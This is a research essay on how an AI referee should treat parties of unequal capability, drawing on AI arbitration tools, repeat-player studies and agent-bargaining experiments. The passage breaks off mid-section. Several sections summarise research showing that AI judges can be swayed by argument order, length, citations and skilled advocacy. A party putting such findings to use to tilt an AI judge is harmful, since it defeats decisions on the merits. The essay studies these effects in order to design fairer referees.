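# How an AI referee should treat parties with very unequal capabilities

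## What an AI referee is and what equal treatment can mean

An AI referee is an AI system that arbitrates, mediates, or sets and applies the rules between parties with opposed interests. The parties might be a company and its customer, a government agency and a citizen, or two people who have each sent an AI agent (a program that plans and acts on its user's behalf) to bargain for them. Neutrality is fairly easy to describe when the two sides are about equally able, because the referee applies the same rules to both. It is harder to describe when one side has more money, better records, more experience or a better agent. The stronger side may then win under identical rules even when its case doesn't deserve to, while help for the weaker side can look like favouritism and sometimes is favouritism.

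An AI referee can be an arbitrator, a mediator or a rule-setter. An arbitrator considers both sides' cases and issues a binding decision. A mediator can only propose terms, and either party may refuse them and keep whatever it would have had without a deal. A rule-setter doesn't decide individual disputes but sets the procedure under which others deal with one another. For example, marketplace software might set when AI agents may bid, what they must disclose and which bid wins. Each role gives the referee different ways to deal with unequal capabilities. An arbitrator can ask a question or demand a document. A rule-setter never sees the details of each trade, but it can choose an auction in which clever bidding gives no advantage.

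### The AI Arbitrator

A working system of the first form already exists. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run private dispute resolution since 1926, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained it on its own past construction awards (more than 1,500, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026)) and refined it with expert-labelled examples. By December 2026, the tool also took two-party, documents-only commercial cases, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page. Both parties have to agree to use it.

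That page and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) together give the procedure:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and parties whose contract calls for AAA arbitration go to the conventional kind.
2. The claimant uploads a statement with evidence and legal authority, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each turn lasts ten business days. If the respondent files nothing, the case goes ahead anyway.
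3. The AI extracts the claims from these statements and summarises the exhibits and the law. Each party checks the summary of its own material and corrects it. The AI then writes up the whole case, with both positions, the key issues and a timeline, and both parties may comment.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects, for instance on the ground of bias, the AAA removes that person and the AI appoints another.
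5. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback, and drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and a division of costs. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and arithmetical slips.

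The AAA says publicly that its tool makes no case decisions on its own. Under its rules, though, both parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which seems the more informative description. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries about automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it contains errors. If that tendency is strong here, the AI's draft will largely determine the decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Automation bias also matters for unequal parties, because if one side's better brief has skewed the draft, a human reviewer who starts from that draft may never notice.

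Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the AAA's tool had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must opt in. The AAA's early figures (20–25% faster, at least 35% cheaper) therefore came from testing, not finished cases. The speed figure also doesn't fit very well with the AAA's projection, reported by Akin Gump, that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent.

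The AI and the human arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. This rule is probably acceptable to two building firms with lawyers, but it can disadvantage a less capable party. A party that doesn't know which of its points is good may leave that point out, and nobody else will supply it.

In the European Union, the AI Act classes a system of this sort as "high-risk". This class covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers AI put to similar use in alternative dispute resolution when, under *Recital 61*, the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The final decision must stay with a human. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists a tool that drafts small-claims decisions among its examples, with no exemption available. The duties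 attached to the class were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. They cover matters such as data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight. None of the duties that Akin Gump lists depends on how far apart the parties are in ability.

### A disputed charge of $4,000

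In an invented case, a large firm has charged a customer $4,000 for another year of a service. The customer says they cancelled the contract by phone before it renewed, but the firm says no cancellation took place. Any recording of the call is on the firm's servers. The firm has a stronger AI agent than the customer and has been through a thousand similar cases, while the customer has been through none. An AI referee must decide who gets the $4,000.

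Nothing about this is far-fetched. Under the AAA's newer consumer rules an arbitrator decides any case worth $25,000 or less on documents alone unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing necessary, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association Announces New Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025). And the AAA expects its AI tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports. (The price would have to change first. Few people will pay $2,500 to contest $4,000.)

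The customer and the firm differ in several ways that call for different remedies. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates the differences that come from AI agents into three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity. The fourth row of the table covers the older gaps in money, information and experience.

| Kind of gap | What it covers | In the $4,000 dispute |
|---|---|---|
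| Availability | Whether a party can get an agent at all, and whether it can afford and operate one | The customer has a free general assistant; the firm has an agent that its staff set up for billing disputes |
| Quality | Core intelligence, speed, reliability, use of outside tools, disposition | The firm's agent can search the billing system; the customer's agent can read only what the customer pastes in |
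| Quantity | How many agents a party can run side by side | The firm has twenty agents draft its answer and others attack the drafts; the customer has one agent and one draft |
| Money, information, experience | Gaps that would exist without any AI | The firm holds the recording and knows which arguments worked in the last thousand cases |

Availability has two layers in this scheme. The first is whether an agent is on sale, legal and technically within reach. The second is whether a person can make use of it, which they can't if they are unable to pay for it, don't speak its language or don't know what to ask. Among the dimensions of quality, Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because intelligence limits how hard a task the agent can do and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. The effect of disposition (how aggressive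 or accommodating an agent tends to be) is less straightforward, since aggression may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service.

Several limited agents may outperform one better agent, particularly if they use different models, tools or instructions. Twenty copies of the same agent add much less, because their outputs overlap. Two people using the same agent can also get quite different results if only one of them knows the subject or knows how to direct the agent.

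These parts can change independently, so a referee who wants to narrow the gap has to know which part is large. If someone gives the customer the same model that the firm uses, the gap in core intelligence closes, but the firm's agent can still search the billing system and the recording is still on the firm's servers. Cheap agents could also shrink some old gaps without any action by a referee, a possibility that Sharp and colleagues take seriously. A customer who could never have hired a lawyer for a $4,000 dispute can now at least get a competent letter.

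Lawyers call a party like this firm a repeat player. It has many similar disputes, so it can learn from them, help shape the rules and use its experience to choose referees. With AI, a party can buy one kind of experience. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute privately run its case through the same reasoning that the AI Arbitrator uses and see a simulated decision. Either side may use such a tool, but a firm with a thousand cases could use it to refine a standard brief and spread the cost over all of them, whereas a customer with one case would benefit only once.

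### Four meanings of equal treatment

A demand that the referee treat the customer and the firm equally could mean at least four things.

Equal treatment could mean applying the same rules to both parties. Under the AAA's procedure, for example, each side gets ten business days per turn and may ask for one five-day extension each time, and a claim and a counterclaim each cost $2,500. Anyone can check that the rules are the same, and the referee doesn't have to estimate how able each party is, so nobody gains by pretending to be weak. But the same rule can affect the parties very differently in practice.

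Equal treatment could also mean giving both sides the same real opportunity to be heard. Suppose either side may ask the referee to order the release of a document or recording. The firm's agent knows this, but the customer doesn't know that a recording might exist, so the customer has less opportunity to use the same right. Fair-trial law calls this second meaning "equality of arms", which requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent.

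Equal treatment could mean the same chance of winning, so that an observer who knew who the parties were but not what the case was about would put the odds at fifty-fifty. It could also mean the same outcome, which here would be $2,000 each.

The third and fourth meanings have an obvious appeal when the match is as lopsided as this one. They are wrong wherever one side has the better case, and some arithmetic shows how wrong. Take a thousand disputes like this one, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the customer is in the right in 300 of them. Let *a* be the chance that a customer who is right wins, and *b* the chance that a customer who is wrong wins. The expected number of mistaken decisions is

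300 × (1 − *a*) + 700 × *b*.

A perfect referee has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it finds for the customer 300 times. A referee that gives every customer an even chance, as a coin flip would, has *a* = *b* = 0.5, so it finds for the customer 500 times and is wrong 500 times.

A referee that the firm's better agent often misleads, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05, would make 155 mistakes, 120 of them in the firm's favour. It would be plainly tilted, but it would make fewer than a third as many mistakes as the coin.

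The referee could also give both sides equal chances without tossing a coin, by aiming for 500 customer wins overall and giving them to the most deserving customers first. This is better than the coin, but only 300 customers are right, so the other 200 wins must go to customers who are wrong, and 200 mistakes is still more than 155. Splitting the money does no better than the coin. It gives $2,000 to the wrong party in each of the thousand cases, or $2 million in all, and the coin misplaces the same total, $4,000 at a time. Splitting also lets a firm bill anyone for anything and expect to keep half.

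So the referee must aim for outcomes that follow the merits, meaning the facts and the applicable rules, regardless of how well each side argues. In the formula, this means pushing *a* towards 1 while keeping *b* close to 0. A rough test is to imagine the two sides trading agents, budgets and experience while the facts and rules stay the same. If the decision would change, it depends on something other than the merits. The firm's overall success rate is a much poorer test, because a firm that is right in 700 cases out of a thousand should win 700 of them.

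By the same formula, careless help can increase mistakes. Suppose the referee in the tilted example leans towards customers in every case, and this raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.8 but also raises *b* from 0.05 to 0.15. Mistakes rise from 155 to 165. Somebody might still prefer this referee because they think a wrongful $4,000 charge hurts a customer more than losing $4,000 hurts a large firm. That is a reasonable view about which mistakes are worse, but it doesn't make the referee more accurate.

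Equal chances are appropriate when there are no merits to decide the outcome. If two people have equally good claims to something they can't divide, a coin toss is fair. A horse race doesn't need a just winner, and close finishes are more fun to watch and bet on, so racing officials make the better horses carry extra weight. This is the familiar sense of "handicap", but the word is older than this use.

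The word "handicap" comes from "hand in cap", a barter game that Samuel Pepys recorded first encountering in September 1660. Two players proposed to swap possessions of unequal worth, and an umpire named the sum that the owner of the lesser item should add. Everyone put forfeit money in a cap. The players then drew out their hands, full or empty, to show whether they accepted the umpire's terms. If both accepted or both refused, the umpire took the forfeits. If only one accepted, that player took them. If the umpire named a lopsided sum, one player would probably accept and the other refuse, so the umpire would go unpaid.

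Racing borrowed the word "handicap" in the eighteenth century, and its meaning shifted. The umpire in the barter game made up for a difference between the goods, regardless of which trader bargained better, while a racing official makes up for a difference between the runners. In the $4,000 dispute, the difference between the two cases should decide the outcome, so a handicap should do less than it does in racing. It should cancel the advantage of a better agent but not that of a better case. This is hard because either advantage makes a party's file more convincing to the referee.

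## How the stronger party gains under identical rules

A firm can win a case like the $4,000 dispute when it ought to lose, without breaking any rules. Some of its advantages arise within the case itself. Its agent may argue better, making a mediocre defence look like a good one. The firm also has better information and more experience, and it can wait longer. A customer who needs the money for rent may take $1,500 now, while the firm loses almost nothing by waiting another three months.

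The firm can also gain an advantage before the referee reads anything. It can choose which disputes to fight and settle the rest. It can influence the rules, starting with its own contract, and it may have a say in who the referee is. An attentive referee can correct for a slick argument, but it has much less power over a contract that the firm's lawyers wrote three years ago. A contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other's, therefore covers only part of the problem.

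### Repeat players in court

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) gives the standard account of how this happens in court. He distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who go often, have little at stake in any one case, and have the resources to pursue their long-run interests. An insurance company is a repeat player, and the accident victim who sues it is a one-shotter. Repeat players are usually richer, but Galanter gives the exception of the destitute alcoholic, who is in court all the time and gets almost none of the benefits.

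Galanter counted nine advantages that the repeat player has in litigation. It writes the form contract and keeps the records, so it starts preparing its case before there is a dispute. It has specialists on hand, and each new case costs it little to start. Its staff get to know the court's staff. Galanter cites research on a court whose clerk seemed more receptive to the creditors' version of events because he knew the creditors but not the debtors. The repeat player also has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable.

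A repeat player can also average its risk over many cases. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each of a thousand customers has an even chance of winning $4,000 from a firm. If the firm fights them all, it will pay out close to $2 million, so it can treat each claim as a $2,000 cost. Each customer will get either $4,000 or nothing, and a cautious one may well accept $1,200 rather than risk getting nothing. If they all do, the firm saves $800,000 without a referee deciding any of the claims, so the saving doesn't depend on a referee's mistake.

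The remaining four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby for the rules they want, can tell which rules will matter in practice, and can pay to have those applied. They can also influence the law by choosing which cases a court decides. Galanter's best example comes from Macaulay's research on car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the decision would guide later cases. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they didn't. The dealers who settled may have been happy with the money. But the decided cases came to favour manufacturers, which could happen even if judges decided every case correctly.

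That can bias an AI referee that learns from past decisions. Settled cases produce no award, and a firm that settles selectively will settle the ones where the customer had a good point. A model trained on the firm's decided disputes could therefore learn that customers are right less often than they are, even if every decision in its training data was correct. The effect is probably milder for the AAA's tool, since both sides of a construction dispute are usually businesses.

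Galanter also saw forces that work against the stronger party. A one-shotter has no future cases in which to face reprisals, so it can fight as hard as it likes. Large organisations also make mistakes. Insurers, for example, sometimes go to court over big claims they ought to settle, because settling would put somebody's career at risk. Galanter described the whole essay as speculative, and other researchers have been testing it since.

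### Do repeat players win more?

Stronger parties often do better in court, but it depends on the court. Appeal courts uphold most decisions, so a group's raw win rate mostly reflects how often it was defending the earlier decision. Researchers therefore use a measure called net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that a group wins minus the share that its opponents win when they appeal against it. If businesses win 35% of their appeals and their opponents win 25% of appeals against them, businesses have a net advantage of 10 points. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) collected the earlier results, some of which appear here in percentage points. The government column covers national governments, except in the Philippines, where it covers all levels.

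| Court | Government | Big business | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | no figure | +6.4 | −1.5 |
| US courts of appeals (three circuits), 1986 | +45.1 | +5.9 | −18.2 |
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −19.3 | −17.4 |
| Canadian Supreme Court | +20.4 | +15.0 | −9.6 |
| Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 | −10.8 | no figure | +13.7 |

In the state supreme courts, the stronger party's edge averaged only about 5 points. In the US Supreme Court, the justices' ideology predicted the results better than the parties' resources did, and poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. Songer and colleagues' own study used a random sample of published decisions from every federal appeals circuit between 1925 and 1988. Well-organised repeat players won much more often in these cases than one-shotters with few resources. The gap persisted through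 decades of political change on the bench and remained when the researchers allowed for the judges' politics.

Most of these studies had to guess at the parties' resources from the type of party. Khan (2015), in *'To Have and Have Not'*, had data on the actual wealth of the people who used some early civil courts. The repeat players were richer, but outcomes didn't depend on wealth and had more to do with the type of case. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's article and the work it inspired, argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation, and that it still wasn't clear that the "haves" come out ahead there.

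Win rates can't settle whether the stronger party has an advantage. According to figures Galanter cites, the US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. A party that selective should win most of its appeals even before a perfect referee. Khan's finding of equal results could also hide an advantage, if the rich plaintiffs tended to sue on weaker claims.

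There is better evidence about one route, good lawyers. Szmer and Songer, in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined case data with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers contribute independently to the repeat players' success. Some of that contribution may still come from lawyers choosing better cases. To show that capability changes decisions, a researcher needs something close to an experiment, which arbitration provides.

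### Choosing the arbitrator

Disputes between US investors and stockbrokers go to arbitration under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. Both sides get the same list of arbitrators, which a computer picks at random. From 2007 to 2017, each list had ten names. Each side could strike up to four, for any reason, and ranked the rest. The remaining arbitrator with the best combined rank heard the case.

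This rule is about as symmetrical as a rule can be, but it favors the firm when only the firm knows the arbitrators' leanings. Suppose the ten arbitrators are numbered from 1 (friendliest to consumers) to 10 (friendliest to the industry). If both sides know the numbers, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the consumer strikes 7 to 10, and 5 or 6 decides the case. If the consumer knows nothing and strikes four names at random, the firm still strikes 1 to 4, and a surviving arbitrator's expected number is 7.5. The firm's ranking of the survivors then pushes the choice higher.

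Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019 and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. Leaning towards the industry wouldn't improve an arbitrator's chance of selection if both sides were equally well informed. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

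For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the full lists of candidate arbitrators, so they could compare arbitrators who were up for the same case. This rules out the alternative explanation that industry-friendly arbitrators end up with different cases. The firms were better than consumers at striking out the arbitrators they didn't want. Their advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the consumer had a lawyer who specialised in it. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators to help them decide whom to strike.

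The firm's knowledge can also shift the whole pool of arbitrators towards firms, an effect that no comparison within a list can detect. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so if the firm knows who leans which way and the consumer doesn't, any arbitrator who wants work has a reason to lean towards firms. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this to the data and estimate that selecting arbitrators with no input from either party would raise the average award by $60,000, or 8 percentage points of the sum claimed. The firms' better strikes account for about 60% of this difference, and the shift in the pool, which even a well-informed consumer can't avoid, accounts for the other 40%.

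The $60,000 figure is less solid than the 50% figure because it depends on the model. The model also implies that giving each side more strikes would substantially lower consumers' awards, because firms know better how to use them. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000 on average, since arbitrators would have more to gain by pleasing firms. People had proposed both reforms to help consumers, and they probably would help if consumers were well informed.

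### Choosing the AI model

Somebody has to choose which model serves as an AI referee. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test of how much this choice matters, using 99 real customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon sends some disputes to Kleros, an online platform where randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The models got the same decision rules as the jurors. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' decisions.

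Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed with its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in 11 of the 99 cases. Ten of those rulings moved from the customer to the company, and the company's win rate rose from 86% to 95%. Most of the change came from a stricter view of the burden of proof. In one case, the customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 thought this looked like fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

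The test can't show which version was right. It was also small and covered only one company's disputes, and Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who wrote it up, all hold posts at Kleros. But the differences are too large for the designer of a referee to ignore. A firm that could choose between the two versions in its contract would change the result in one case out of nine.

A firm needs years of hearings to learn which human arbitrators tend to favor it. It could test every available AI model on a thousand old disputes in an afternoon, while a customer has no old disputes to use. If model developers earned money whenever a firm named their model in a contract, they would face the same temptation to favor firms as FINRA's arbitrators.

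Wolters Kluwer suggests lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a right to challenge the choice, and panels of several models. A panel should average out the quirks of individual models, but it won't remove a bias they share, and it won't help much if the firm picks the panel. If the securities results carry over, disclosure and challenge rights would also favour the firm, because it would know which models to challenge. It seems better to let neither party choose, for example by drawing the model at random from a list that neither controls.

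### When AI agents bargain with each other

Researchers can test the effect of a better agent most cleanly in bargaining, because they can have a strong agent and a weak one sell the same thing. (There is usually no correct price for a second-hand bicycle, so a bad deal isn't an injustice in the way that a wrong award is. The experiments show how far capability moves outcomes, not how often it defeats the merits.)

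For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees volunteered in December 2025 to let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each person got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking their users for approval.

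Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people handed over the goods.

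Users with Opus completed about two more deals each than users with Haiku. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12 and the mean was $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

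An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Users who were assigned the weak model couldn't make up for it by telling it to bargain aggressively, because those instructions had no clear effect on any outcome. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less.

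The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues for small sums, so the market was a very friendly one. Anthropic also warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling, though finding better opportunities would still benefit the user.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. They separately tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, and the larger ones got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against the same weak buyer (GPT-3.5), while changing the buyer's model against the same weak seller moved it by only 2.6. If that holds more generally,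 a customer who pays for a better shopping agent will gain little from it. Part of the reason may be that only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers with generous budgets also settled too early, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report a result in *LLM Rationalis?* that seems to point the other way, but their design can't show whether a better model would beat a worse one. They found that bargaining ability did not improve with better models, and that models mostly ignored how strong their position was. They tested four fairly small OpenAI models, and each one bargained only against itself, so the same model was on both the winning and losing sides of every negotiation.

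The relationship between capability and bargaining results is more complicated when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller didn't. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the joint gains when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got only 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got better terms partly by holding out longer.

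Across companies, this ordering did not hold. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the best models from the other two companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro split the gains almost evenly against itself but took two thirds of them as a buyer against the others. A referee that wanted to handicap the stronger agent would therefore need results from the same kind of dispute, in the same role and preferably against the same opponent, rather than a general ranking of models.

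Patience had a far larger effect than capability, company or any other factor Liang and Xu measured. They told both agents how fast each side's gains would shrink with delay. For a patient party, a deal one round later was worth 90% as much; for an impatient one, it was worth 40% as much. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share ranged from about 67% when only the buyer was patient to about 26% when only the seller was. Liang and Xu report that all the factors in their analysis together explain only about 15% of the variation in how agents split the gains, and that patience accounts for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total variation. A more capable agent would not relieve a customer's financial pressure to settle quickly.

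In 19.2% of cases, the weakest models also made the mistake of accepting a contract that would lose one side money, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering made nearly all of these mistakes, so this gap may close as people stop using them.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews some of this early evidence and mentions a proposal to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certification could work in an open market with plenty of trading partners, but it can't help the customer in the $4,000 dispute, who already has an opponent. The paper also predicts that AI agents will do a lot of good, mainly by weakening the power that online platforms have over their users.

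### Losing without noticing

After Project Deal, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked what they thought. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

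With only 28 people, the survey needed a split of 20 to 8 to reach significance, so it doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference at all. But they clearly couldn't tell reliably, even with the alternatives in front of them. A customer with a real dispute sees one result and has nothing to compare it with. Sharp and colleagues point out that people who can't afford other help are also likely to depend more heavily on their agents. Someone in that position may well ask the same weak agent whether the deal was good.

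Even people who know they have a grievance often do nothing about it. Galanter calls this "lumping it". *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, Advicenow's short summary of his essay, notes that claimants who lack information or access do this all the time.

So a referee can't wait for the weaker side to complain. The losers may not know they were at a disadvantage, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that its decisions were fair. Anthropic found the price gap only because it ran the same market several times with different agents. An AI referee could do something similar with little effort by applying the swapped-agent test to a sample of closed disputes. It would have a stronger agent rewrite the customer's side from the same facts, decide each case again and count how many results change. This check would miss any advantage the firm secured before the dispute began, such as a one-sided contract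 or a choice of model that favors it, so somebody other than the referee has to look for those.

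## Keeping style, order and reputation from swaying an AI judge

A firm can benefit from an AI judge's biases even if neither party has a say in which model decides. The firm's answer in the $4,000 dispute might run to eight tidy pages with numbered exhibits and case citations, signed by a well-known law firm, while the customer's statement might be three paragraphs typed on a phone. The AI judge has no stake in the firm's success, but researchers have found that such a judge's verdict can shift with a text's length, its citations and which side comes first.

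The order in which an AI judge reads the parties' submissions can favour a repeat player, even though a party can't pay for its place in that order as it can for length, polish and citations. A repeat player tends to be on the same side every time, like a lender that always claims or a service company that always responds. If the responding party comes second and the model leans towards whoever comes second, the service company benefits in every case.

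### How large the effects are

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the effects of order and length on eight models: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from MiniMax, another Chinese company. They used LLMBar, a non-legal benchmark of 419 pairs of answers to instructions, in which the judge picks the answer that follows the instruction better. When they reversed the order of the answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. When they padded answers with a fixed string of harmless filler, they measured a verbosity bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for MiniMax.

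More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (correlation −0.96), but a newer release isn't always steadier. The latest MiniMax model, at 14.7%, was the least steady of its family. Polling the same model several times barely helps, because it repeats its mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time on a single vote and 48.2% of the time by majority of five votes.

The best evidence for legal disputes comes from Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so both answers were defensible. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Suttle and Lillis then showed randomly drawn arguments for each side to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning.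 If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the range was about 66% to 79%.

Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least steady, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. The latter was also, on average, the judge least affected by the advocates' skill. A developer who tested only for resistance to skilled advocacy might therefore have chosen it, when it was probably just bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one.

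Some of the strong advocate's success may be deserved. A better advocate may find a point that the judge would have missed, and a good point ought to win. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having a model argue against itself, with only one copy seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight pairings they tried, though usually by a small margin, so content counts for something. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, and neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The judges may be reacting to features that lawyers don't care about. (The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are a shaky yardstick.)

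Models also differ in what they reward. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A firm that can test its standard brief on the model in advance will discover which approach it favours.

Citations can also have a large effect on an AI judge. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took pairs of answers to factual questions and added source labels and evidence blocks to one answer in each pair without changing its substance, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the answer with the citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the whole effect, and source labels alone had a strong effect. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose the right one at least 93% of the time, so the additions seem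 to matter most in close cases.

The evidence on reputation is thinner. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) describes tests that changed a single detail, such as the prestige of someone's occupation, in otherwise identical cases. The models showed a smaller halo effect (the tendency to think better of a person because of one impressive trait) than people do, though the models differed significantly from one another. This is mildly reassuring, but results for a prestigious job may not hold for other cues, such as a famous law firm's letterhead.

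Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, strengthened one side's advocate over a whole simulated trial. AI agents played the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant in real Chinese civil cases. An AI evaluator then scored each simulated judgment against the real court's, mainly on the conclusion, the sums awarded and the division of liability. The scores therefore measure the quality of the judgment, not how often each side won.

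| Condition (30 cases) | Average quality score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |

Chen and colleagues strengthened a party by changing its role instructions. They think a stronger plaintiff improves the judgment because the plaintiff's statement sets out the claims, the remedies and who is responsible. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases, so any push in their favour would bring the simulated judgments closer to the real ones. The sample is small, and Kimi-K2.5 served as both judge and evaluator. Still, the drop with a stronger defendant is a bad sign for the $4,000 dispute, where the firm is the defendant.

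### Does a strict judge protect the weaker party?

A party can also supply a sympathetic story. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether such stories sway AI models, using an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation afterwards, and in others he ridiculed the court. The versions also differed in whether the precedent in the file favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, which, unlike the defendant's likeability, was legally relevant.

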